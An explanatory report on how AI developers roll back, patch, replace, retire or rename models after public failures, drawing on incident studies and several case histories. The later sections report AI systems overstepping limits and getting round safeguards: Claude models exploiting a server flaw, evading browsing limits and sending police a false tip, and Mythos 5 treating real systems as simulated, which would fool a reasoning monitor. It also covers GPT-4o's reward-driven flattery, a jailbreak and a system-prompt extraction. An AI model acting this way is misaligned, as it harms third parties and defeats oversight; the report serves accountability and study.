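# Replacing or repairing an AI model after a public failure

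## What can be repaired, replaced or renamed

After an AI system fails in public, the company behind it can go back to an earlier version, correct the current one, replace it with a newly trained model, switch it off, or carry on under another name. Often it does several of these within a few weeks. Users then want to know whether the product is safe now. Regulators and courts have a harder problem, because whatever the company showed or promised before the failure was about a model that may no longer be running.

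Some of these failures involve serious harm. In October 2026 a family sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle. The family alleges that ChatGPT guided her in lowering the dose of her epilepsy medicine and that she died of a seizure, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Three months earlier a Florida man had sued the company, alleging that its chatbot's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

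Both complaints concern "ChatGPT", the name of a product that has several layers. A developer can change some of these layers overnight and others only over months.

### The layers of a deployed system

Strictly, a model is a trained network with a fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network behaves. If the weights change, it is a different model, even if it keeps the same name. The system is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools and product interface. In everyday speech, people often use "the model" to mean either.

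The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, called base training, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and it picks up most of what it can state about medicines, law or cookery. This round takes months and a great deal of money, so no developer repeats it to correct one bad answer.

Later training turns the base model into something that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers first tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The mix of signals strongly affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up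 and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The updated GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. A fault like that is spread through the weights, so an engineer can't fix it by deleting a line of code.

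The system prompt is much easier to change. It consists of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the developer gives the model before any user writes. But an edit applies only where that prompt is used. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes on its *System prompts* page that changes to the prompt in its apps do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

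Safeguards are filters, limits and monitors that are separate from a model's weights. Many are smaller AI models called classifiers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged. Developers also stack safeguards so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as defence-in-depth, with protections in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Because safeguards are separate from the weights, a company can also cover a fault with a filter and leave the weights unchanged.

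The last layer is the product, which consists of the chat window, the warnings, the data it can reach, and the rules on which customer gets which model. OpenAI's health feature in ChatGPT, which lets people link their medical records, shows why those rules can matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, so two people with identical lab results could get answers from different models.

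The GPT-4o episode is a rare case in which the timing of two of these changes is public. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began moving all users back to the previous weights. This took about 24 hours because the company was trying not to cause new problems.

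An invented example helps separate the layers. An online pharmacy runs CareLine, a support chatbot for orders and refills, on Model A, which the pharmacy trained itself. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot answers that the usual dose is fine. The combination can cause severe bleeding. She ends up in hospital, her son posts the conversation, and Model A becomes a distrusted model, meaning one that users, regulators or its own developer doubt.

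| Layer | What it contributes in CareLine | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | General knowledge about medicines, with gaps | Months |
| Later training | A tendency towards quick, reassuring answers | Days to weeks, plus testing |
| System prompt | Instructions about orders and refills, with nothing on combining medicines | Hours |
| Safeguards | A filter for questions about overdoses, but none for drug interactions | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a new classifier |
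| Product | A chat window with no button for reaching a pharmacist | Hours to hide a feature, longer to build one |

Any row could have produced the warfarin answer, or several together, and finding out which takes an investigation.

### Five responses

A **rollback** is a return to an earlier version that was already in use. If the pharmacy had updated Model A in March, it could restore the January weights, but it would lose whatever else the March update had improved. The name would stay the same, and so would the system prompt and the filters unless the company reverted those too. The January version has the advantage of having already served real customers. But a rollback helps only if the update introduced the fault. If the January weights would also have approved the ibuprofen but nobody asked, the fault will still be there after the rollback. Outsiders who saved answers from before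 the rollback can compare them with new ones, while others have to rely on the company's announcement.

A **patch** is a change meant to correct a fault while the model or product stays in service. The pharmacy could apply one at almost any layer. The easiest patch is a sentence in the system prompt that sends all questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist. This leaves Model A's weights unchanged, so a customer who words the question oddly may still get the old answer. Outsiders seldom see such edits, and they saw OpenAI's in April 2025 largely by luck. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated GPT-4o into revealing its hidden prompt, and then compared that prompt with the one used after the rollback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two prompts and quoted an OpenAI employee who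 described the new wording as an "antidote". Anthropic publishes core system prompts for its apps, but for current models it publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off.

The pharmacy could instead add a filter. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July under the same name. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one technical change, a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Similarly, CareLine's filter would stop the warfarin answer but would probably also block questions about whether to take ibuprofen with food. An outsider would notice the refusals but could not tell from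 them whether Model A itself had improved.

The third kind of patch is more training, on examples of the right answer. This changes the weights, so strictly the result is a new model. People call it a patch because the company starts from the existing weights and aims to fix one fault, but there is no clear point at which a large patch becomes a replacement. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, and had kept the same name throughout. Outsiders would notice the pharmacy's retraining only through different answers, unless the company published a version number.

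A **successor** is a newly trained model that takes over the old one's work. If the pharmacy moves CareLine to Model B, every weight may differ, while the chat window, the system prompt and the filters can stay the same. Successors arrive quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. At that pace, a developer may well have a replacement nearly ready when a failure becomes public. Its training would have begun before then, so nobody would have designed it with that failure in mind. Outsiders can usually see more of a successor than of a patch, because they get a new model name, often a system card (the report in which a developer publishes a model's safety tests and their results), and a running model to question. They can ask Model B about warfarin, but if the answer is right, they still cannot tell whether the new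 weights or a new line in the prompt produced it.

**Retirement** means ending access to a model, whether or not anyone keeps the weights. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, it is the last of several stages. A "legacy" model gets no more updates, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, and requests to a "retired" model fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement.

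A retired model can be preserved and sometimes returned to service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* restates the company's commitment to preserve model weights. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly brought it back after users protested. It later set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026, and by then, Futurism reported, nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on the model. If the pharmacy retires Model A, outsiders can confirm this at once because the model stops answering, but they can no longer ask it about warfarin. Anthropic counts researchers' loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

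**Renaming** changes the public name of a product or model, with or without a technical change, as when CareLine becomes WellDesk. If the company does nothing else, the weights, prompt and filters that produced the warfarin answer stay in place, and the next customer on warfarin may well get the same answer. The public can easily see the new name, but it is much harder to see that nothing else has changed, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts even when the weights do not.

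### New models under old names, old models under new ones

Companies combine these responses. Alongside the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced work on training techniques, system prompts and guardrails. Combinations that change the model or its name, but not both, mislead most easily.

The label "chat-latest" in OpenAI's API points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and software that called the label got the newer version without a code change. OpenAI is open about this. Its research manager Ted Sanders, whom Willison quoted in June 2025, said that the company never silently changes API models, with the explicit exception of the similar label "chatgpt-4o-latest". A model's behaviour can change under a fixed name too. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images,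 kept both names, and advised customers who relied on images to run their tests again.

A new name can also be given to a product whose underlying model hasn't changed. In November 2026 OpenAI released "healthcare" configurations of models that were already on sale, including one of GPT-6 Astra. Each configuration adds software for clinical questions and sends web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. These additions change the system around the model but not the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two names refer to the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

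Users of a model sold under one name may get answers from two different models, even within the same afternoon. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not easily tell which model they were getting, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

None of these companies hid the arrangement, but a company that wanted people to forget a failure could use the same methods. The pharmacy could quietly replace Model A with Model B and keep the CareLine name, and customers wouldn't notice, even though every weight had changed. Or it could keep Model A, add one sentence to the prompt and relaunch it as WellDesk, which would look like a fresh start.

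### Three questions

In May 2026 OpenAI faced another lawsuit, from parents whose son had died after taking a combination of drugs. According to AI Directory, a spokesperson said that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that the company has been strengthening its safeguards. Tzur Gueta (2026) reports in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor") that, in the Seattle case, the company replied that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

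Both replies may be accurate, and a reader could accept every word of them and still not know three things.

1. Is the fault gone? Switching off Model A does not establish what Model B will answer when someone on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, or asks the same thing about aspirin.
2. Does the earlier safety evidence still apply? That evidence is the test results, incident records and experience in use that support a claim about how safe a model is. If the pharmacy argues that Model A's bad record has nothing to do with Model B, it needs a reason for still relying on Model A's good test results.
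3. Do earlier promises still bind? Suppose the pharmacy had assured a regulator that CareLine would refer every question about medicines to a pharmacist. That promise might attach to Model A, to the name CareLine or to the company, and once Model B is running as WellDesk, only a promise that attached to the company would clearly survive.

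## What developers have usually done

After an AI failure reaches the press, the most common response is a public statement. Reports of a company changing or withdrawing the product are much rarer. This evidence comes from three public databases of AI incidents, which all rely mainly on news coverage: the volunteer-run AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

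### How often each response appears

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses ten kinds of action to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents that AIAAIC had collected before December 2024. One incident can involve several kinds.

| Reported action | Incidents | Share of all 1,060 | Share in which an AI company took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | 46.1% |
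| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | 6.8% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | 0% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | 3.7% |

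AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and design changes in 109. The categories of corrective action are broader than their names suggest. The 47 discontinuations include both Microsoft's closure of its chatbot Tay and FaceApp's removal of a single photo filter. Tesla's recall of about 50,000 cars to remove an "Assertive" driving mode counts as a recall, although it also ended a feature.

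AIAAIC records misuse as well as faulty models, so the table's one-in-ten figure is not the share of faulty models that developers repair. In one incident, police arrested a Massachusetts man for cyberstalking with AI-generated nude images. In another, a German magazine ran an AI-generated interview and then fired its editor. The developer may have had no fault to correct in cases like these, but they still count in the 1,060. The share that leads to a design change could well be higher among failures like CareLine's warfarin answer.

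GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did most of the counting. After the researchers built the ten categories by hand from 200 incidents, the model read the summary and linked articles for each incident, listed who had done what, and chose the categories that applied. When three people coded a sample of 200 incidents to check its answers, the model was right 87% of the time about actions and 79% about who had taken them. That is accurate enough to establish that statements far outnumber discontinuations, but the small counts are less reliable. If the model had wrongly recorded a discontinuation in just 1% of the incidents that lacked one, about ten of the 47 discontinuations would be errors.

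A larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure for corrective action, mostly because it counts differently. It drew 9,705 entries from all three databases, with one news article for each. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, removed 2,803 articles that reported no response or did not describe an AI incident. The final dataset had 6,893 classified records, each with up to five labels from a list of 32. Depending on the database, between 19.5% and 25.2% of these records mentioned a "corrective or restrictive" action, such as disabling a feature, withdrawing a model or pausing its use in one country. These percentages exclude the articles that reported no response. They also count records rather than separate failures, and one failure can have several records. Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about refunds,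 appears in all three databases.

One label in that category, "system and feature restrictions", is the closest match for a developer pulling a faulty model. Human annotators often disagreed about when to use it. In a check on 300 records, one annotator applied it to 39 and the other to 56, while GPT-5-mini applied it to 50. The researchers chose the sample to include rare labels, so these counts don't estimate how common such restrictions are. Both annotators and GPT-5-mini worked from the label names without the definitions. Across all labels, GPT-5-mini's choices matched each annotator's more closely than the annotators' choices matched each other, so much of the uncertainty seems to come from the categories themselves.

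### What the statements contain

The 541 statements that Xiao and colleagues counted include denials and excuses as well as apologies and promises, so not all of them committed a company to changing anything. For example, Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's error and promised an update. Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

Popchanovska and colleagues classify denial separately from actions that might reduce harm. They reason that denial leaves the system unchanged and delays information that regulators, courts and the public need, so people may go on being exposed to the fault. Under their rules, a company that disputes technical details while fixing the problem is not in denial, but one that publicly denies responsibility and also takes some corrective action gets both labels. OpenAI combined the two responses in Italy in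 2023. After the data protection authority restricted its use of Italians' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service. It also said it believed it had complied with European data protection law all along.

Denial accounts for only 288 of the study's 23,994 labels and appears in 3.3% to 4.4% of records. The researchers think this is too low, because a company that stays silent rarely gets an article written about it. But some of the 288 labels are doubtful and may make the count too high. For example, one was applied to a record in which an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

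Detailed accounts from developers are scarcer still. In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging reports that contained an official response from the developer or deployer (the organisation that puts a system into use). They hoped that companies would explain what had gone wrong, so that others could avoid the same mistake. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 48 of 962 incidents had at least one tagged report. Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition, which requires a proactive and direct acknowledgement of the incident.

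The editors applied the tag to many things besides official responses, so that figure does not mean that 97% of developers failed to respond. Some of the tagged reports described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Others quoted comments the company had made to a journalist, in which it often shifted the blame. For example, when hospitals found that a model for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could have tailored it to their own practice. Richards and colleagues found that in the official responses, companies promised to learn and improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

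The same study offers tentative evidence, from very few cases, that a company's response depends on the victim's standing. Microsoft published a blog post when one of its products harmed individual users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one harmed an organisation. The researchers also found no tagged response from a large technology company in the incidents where another business had deployed its language model. If a pharmacy had licensed CareLine's model instead of training it, its customers might have heard only from the pharmacy.

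### How products come to be abandoned

Withdrawal is rare in the counts, but *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how it happens. It covers 40 campaigns against algorithms used in welfare, policing, hiring, health care and consumer products. In 24 of the 40 cases, organisations had abandoned the algorithm in at least one of the places that used it. This share can't be used to estimate how often organisations abandon algorithms, because the researchers searched for campaigns that demanded abandonment and chose well-documented ones.

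In a typical campaign, critics learned that an algorithm existed or did harm, gathered and publicised evidence, and drew the owner into an argument. The owner then decided whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone, and many tried a repair first. Some owners began by attacking the evidence. After an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment after an outcry. The association later abandoned the chatbot.

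Publicity sped up decisions to withdraw systems. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Court cases took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement. Companies withdrew consumer products faster than governments withdrew their systems, partly because consumers knew they were dealing with an algorithm. A stand-alone chatbot was also easier to switch off than a program that other work depended on. When courts ruled against benefit algorithms, officials had to train human assessors quickly.

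Owners chose to end most of the abandoned algorithms, but relatively few explained the decision in public, which makes it hard to tell whether a withdrawal is final. Xiao and colleagues note that discontinued features may return in modified form, but they do not count how often this happens. CNET, a technology news site, told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to resume, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. A vendor can also keep selling a product that some customers have dropped. Johnson and colleagues report that PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software to police forces, still had contracts with dozens of US cities after others had dropped it. The company renamed itself Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its product.

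### Patches and successors in the same category

None of the four studies has separate categories for patches and successors. Johnson and colleagues, for example, list the second version of Epic's sepsis model as a repair, but it is a successor in the terms used here. Epic eventually released that version with completely different inputs and a different prediction target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Hospitals would have had little reason to assume that results from the first version still held.

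The other classifications also don't clearly separate replacing a model from repairing it. "Design change" in the AIAAIC study covers both redesigning an algorithm and adjusting a product's safety procedures. "System and feature restrictions" covers withdrawing a whole model, but the study also applied it to a record in which OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT answers questions about personal problems and added reminders to take breaks. If the pharmacy replaced Model A with Model B, a coder could reasonably enter a design change, a discontinuation or both. Keeping Model A and adding one sentence to the system prompt would also be a design change. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the 10.6% figure how often the model that failed was still running afterwards.

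The AIAAIC data also stop in late 2024, so they are of little use for studying the present pattern, in which a developer may release a successor every couple of months whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### What press reports miss

Databases built from press reports miss faults that developers correct without telling anyone. For this reason, Popchanovska and colleagues expect model updates and other internal engineering work to be under-represented, while lawsuits and fines feature prominently. The databases also over-represent failures that attracted attention, and Johnson and colleagues found that owners were more likely to act when criticism went viral. Unreported fixes make developers look less active than they are, but the focus on publicised failures may make them look more active, because developers may also have paid less attention to incidents that never reached a newspaper.

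Announced fixes cause the reverse problem. An article that reports a plan can get the same labels as one that reports a finished change, and the researchers did not check whether companies followed through. After the death of a 16-year-old whose parents sued the company, for example, OpenAI said it was working on easier access to emergency services and stronger protections for teenagers. Sometimes a label describes action taken on a different product. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his sons. The record of that case carries a label for corrective or restrictive action, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its own news-summary tool.

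The databases cannot show whether any of these responses prevented a recurrence. That would require following each product after the response and looking for the same failure, which none of the four studies did. The absence of a second news story is weak evidence that a response worked. If the pharmacy edits CareLine's prompt and no further warfarin case appears in the press, the edit may have worked. But the next customer may also have taken the ibuprofen and come to no harm, or ended up in hospital without anyone connecting it with the chatbot.

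## Finding the fault and stopping the harm

On the day the warfarin conversation spreads, the pharmacy doesn't know why CareLine gave that answer, and other customers are still asking it about their medicines. The pharmacy has to limit the harm before it can explain the failure. These two jobs can conflict, because the most drastic ways of stopping a chatbot also remove the evidence of what went wrong.

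### Containment and its costs

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out the options at a time when most published work dealt with testing before release. It adapted a guide that cybersecurity teams use for computer break-ins, and divided the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Its measures were meant for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of them would also work for a bad answer about ibuprofen. They all assume that the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can't recall copies once anyone can download the weights.

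| Measure | What the pharmacy would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restore the January weights | The March improvements go too, and the fault stays if the January weights share it |
| Disabling a feature | Refuse all questions about combining medicines | Customers with harmless questions get no answer and may ask a worse chatbot |
| Restricting users | Close CareLine to customers with a prescription for a blood thinner | The pharmacy misses anyone who gets the drug elsewhere |
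| Limiting use | Cap the number of questions per hour | There are fewer bad answers, but each answer is as risky as before |
| Full withdrawal | Switch CareLine off | Nobody can order refills through it, and the phone lines fill up |

Withdrawing a model does more damage as other work comes to depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model prone to making things up, after three days. Few other products relied on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once customers had built software on it, because a shutdown could break that software, send the customers to a competitor and, in some industries, cause deaths. They wanted developers to prepare before anything went wrong by writing the right to restrict a model into their contracts, deciding which events should trigger a restriction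 automatically, and arranging a fallback for customers in safety-critical work. CareLine's fallback could be as simple as a pharmacist on the phone.

The same framework includes decommissioning, which can mean deleting the model. The pharmacy could then no longer re-run the conversation to find out what happened, so it should save the weights, the system prompt and the logs before it switches anything off.

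Developers have since used several of these measures. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for nearly three weeks and brought it back with a new classifier. In October it cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet, which would count as a limit on tool use under the framework, though Anthropic may not have had the framework in mind. One of the stricter safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues described is a moratorium that ends only after an independent review. The October measure doesn't require such a review. Anthropic set its own condition for restoring internet access and will decide when it has met it.

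### Changing one layer at a time

To find the faulty layer, engineers can re-run the failed conversation and change one thing at a time. They have to repeat each version many times, because a chatbot's answers vary.

Suppose CareLine approves the ibuprofen in 60 of 100 re-runs, and in 58 with the January weights. The March update therefore didn't cause the fault, and a rollback would have made almost no difference. With one extra sentence in the system prompt, the figure drops to 4. The pharmacy should add that sentence the same day, but this doesn't show that the prompt was at fault, because the weights still favour the wrong answer. The pharmacy's release tests also had a gap, since it released a chatbot that failed more than half the time on a question pharmacists hear constantly.

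Real investigations are seldom this tidy. Three well-known failures had causes in different places, and each called for a different remedy.

### GPT-4o and the reward for flattery

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users is an unusually well-documented case of a fault that came from training. OpenAI said in an early account that a new reward signal based on users' clicks had helped weaken the main reward signal.

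A useful training signal can do damage if it has too much weight. In an invented example, a user describes a reckless business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while a signal based on users' clicks gives the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6. Training then makes flattering answers more likely, in other conversations as well as this one.

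OpenAI did not publish the real percentages. It had reason to use users' feedback clicks, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI also suspected ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of ability and behaviour. Safety tests focused on malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not block a launch. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. The only warning came from some staff who had spent time talking to the model and said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag flattery, and OpenAI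 had no release test for it.

OpenAI launched the update anyway and later admitted that this was the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new reward signal used the same kind of data, so a model trained on it would tend to do well on such a test.

The company then changed its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good, and to add tests for flattery. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

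When a training change introduces a fault, a rollback is a good first step, but it only undoes that change. OpenAI described the restored version of GPT-4o as "more balanced", and it had been discussing the risk of flattery in the model for a while before April, so the older weights may have had a milder form of the same fault. The repair also has to change the reward signals and the release tests. Otherwise, a successor trained and tested in the same way could flatter users just as much, even with GPT-4o retired, as it eventually was.

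### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's failure in February 2024 affected one feature of its Gemini app, image generation. About three weeks after the feature launched, pictures spread on social media that showed people of colour in historical settings where they would not normally appear. Some users accused the tool of anti-white bias. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

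The next day a Google executive gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want variety, but it had not allowed for requests where variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

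Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* calls this only a "partial explanation", and it does leave unclear which part of the system was at fault. "Tuning" could mean further training of Imagen 2, the underlying image model, or instructions that rewrote users' requests before they reached it. It is even harder to tell where the growing caution came from. Fixed weights do not become more cautious over time, so Google must have changed something during development or after launch, but Raghavan did not say what. He also did not explain why Google's tests had missed the problem, though he promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

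After a pause of about six months, Google began restoring images of people in late August 2024, at first for paying subscribers, with a newer model called Imagen 3. Users who got a plausible picture of a medieval king that autumn couldn't tell whether Google had corrected the tuning or the new model responded differently to the same tuning.

Disabling the feature was a proportionate way to contain this fault. It stopped the bad pictures completely and left the rest of the app running, but users also went six months without ordinary pictures of people. If Google's account is right, the tuning needed repair. That didn't require a new image model, and a new model would not guarantee a fix, because engineers who applied the same crude rule about variety to a better model could get the same mistake.

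### Claude on live websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed failures that came partly from how it had set up its tests and partly from the models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models on real sites and servers. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders have little way to check this because Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

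In one incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip through their web page about an unsolved murder, during a test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

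The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The order in which Anthropic searched its records probably accounts for part of that delay. Its review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, where internet access was supposed to be off. The company turned later to tests that, like this one, needed the live web, and among those it looked for the most serious incidents first.

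Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This changed the models' environment but not their weights. It is very effective for internal evaluations, since a model with no connection can't send anyone a form, but it does not cover customers' use of Claude. Some of the evaluations deliberately used the internet to grade Claude on real tasks, so while the suspension lasts, Anthropic has fewer chances to see how its models behave online. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases.

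Anthropic found fault with both the instructions and the model. The Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) reports that the company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, though it accepts that vague tasks come up every day in real use. Anthropic also found that most of the cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. Better instructions would not remove that tendency, and Anthropic said it was modifying Claude's training. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), reports that the company conceded that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its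 developers intend, is not yet sufficient for web search and computer use.

If the test environment allowed the harm, the company should fix the environment first, because the fix is quick and protects against every model tested there. Replacing Haiku 4.5 would have left the next model with the same loose instructions and open connection. But a safer test environment doesn't change the model's own tendency, which will matter again as soon as another safeguard fails, so the company also needs to repair the weights, even if that takes months longer.

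### When the company investigates itself

In all three cases, the company responsible for the failure also diagnosed it. A wrong setting or one bad update is cheaper to fix and less embarrassing than a flaw in how a company trains its models, so companies have a reason to stop looking once they find a shallow cause.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures are a good test of this suspicion because the company diagnosed the same events twice. On 30 July 2026 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than a fault in the models, largely because Claude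 had kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

On 9 September Anthropic revised that diagnosis. Its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the recorded session and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. They searched its training for the source of this biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause.

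The revision matters for the choice of remedy because closing the connection, which could have seemed sufficient under the July account, may not correct the model's behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still misbehaved in about 30% of runs. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

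The suspicion was therefore justified for the July account, which was shallow and made the models look better. Yet Anthropic corrected that account within six weeks, to its own disadvantage. The first error happened at least partly because the company was rushing to disclose. Its hurried search of about 141,000 transcripts also missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic has since engaged to investigate, with access to its transcripts and employees.

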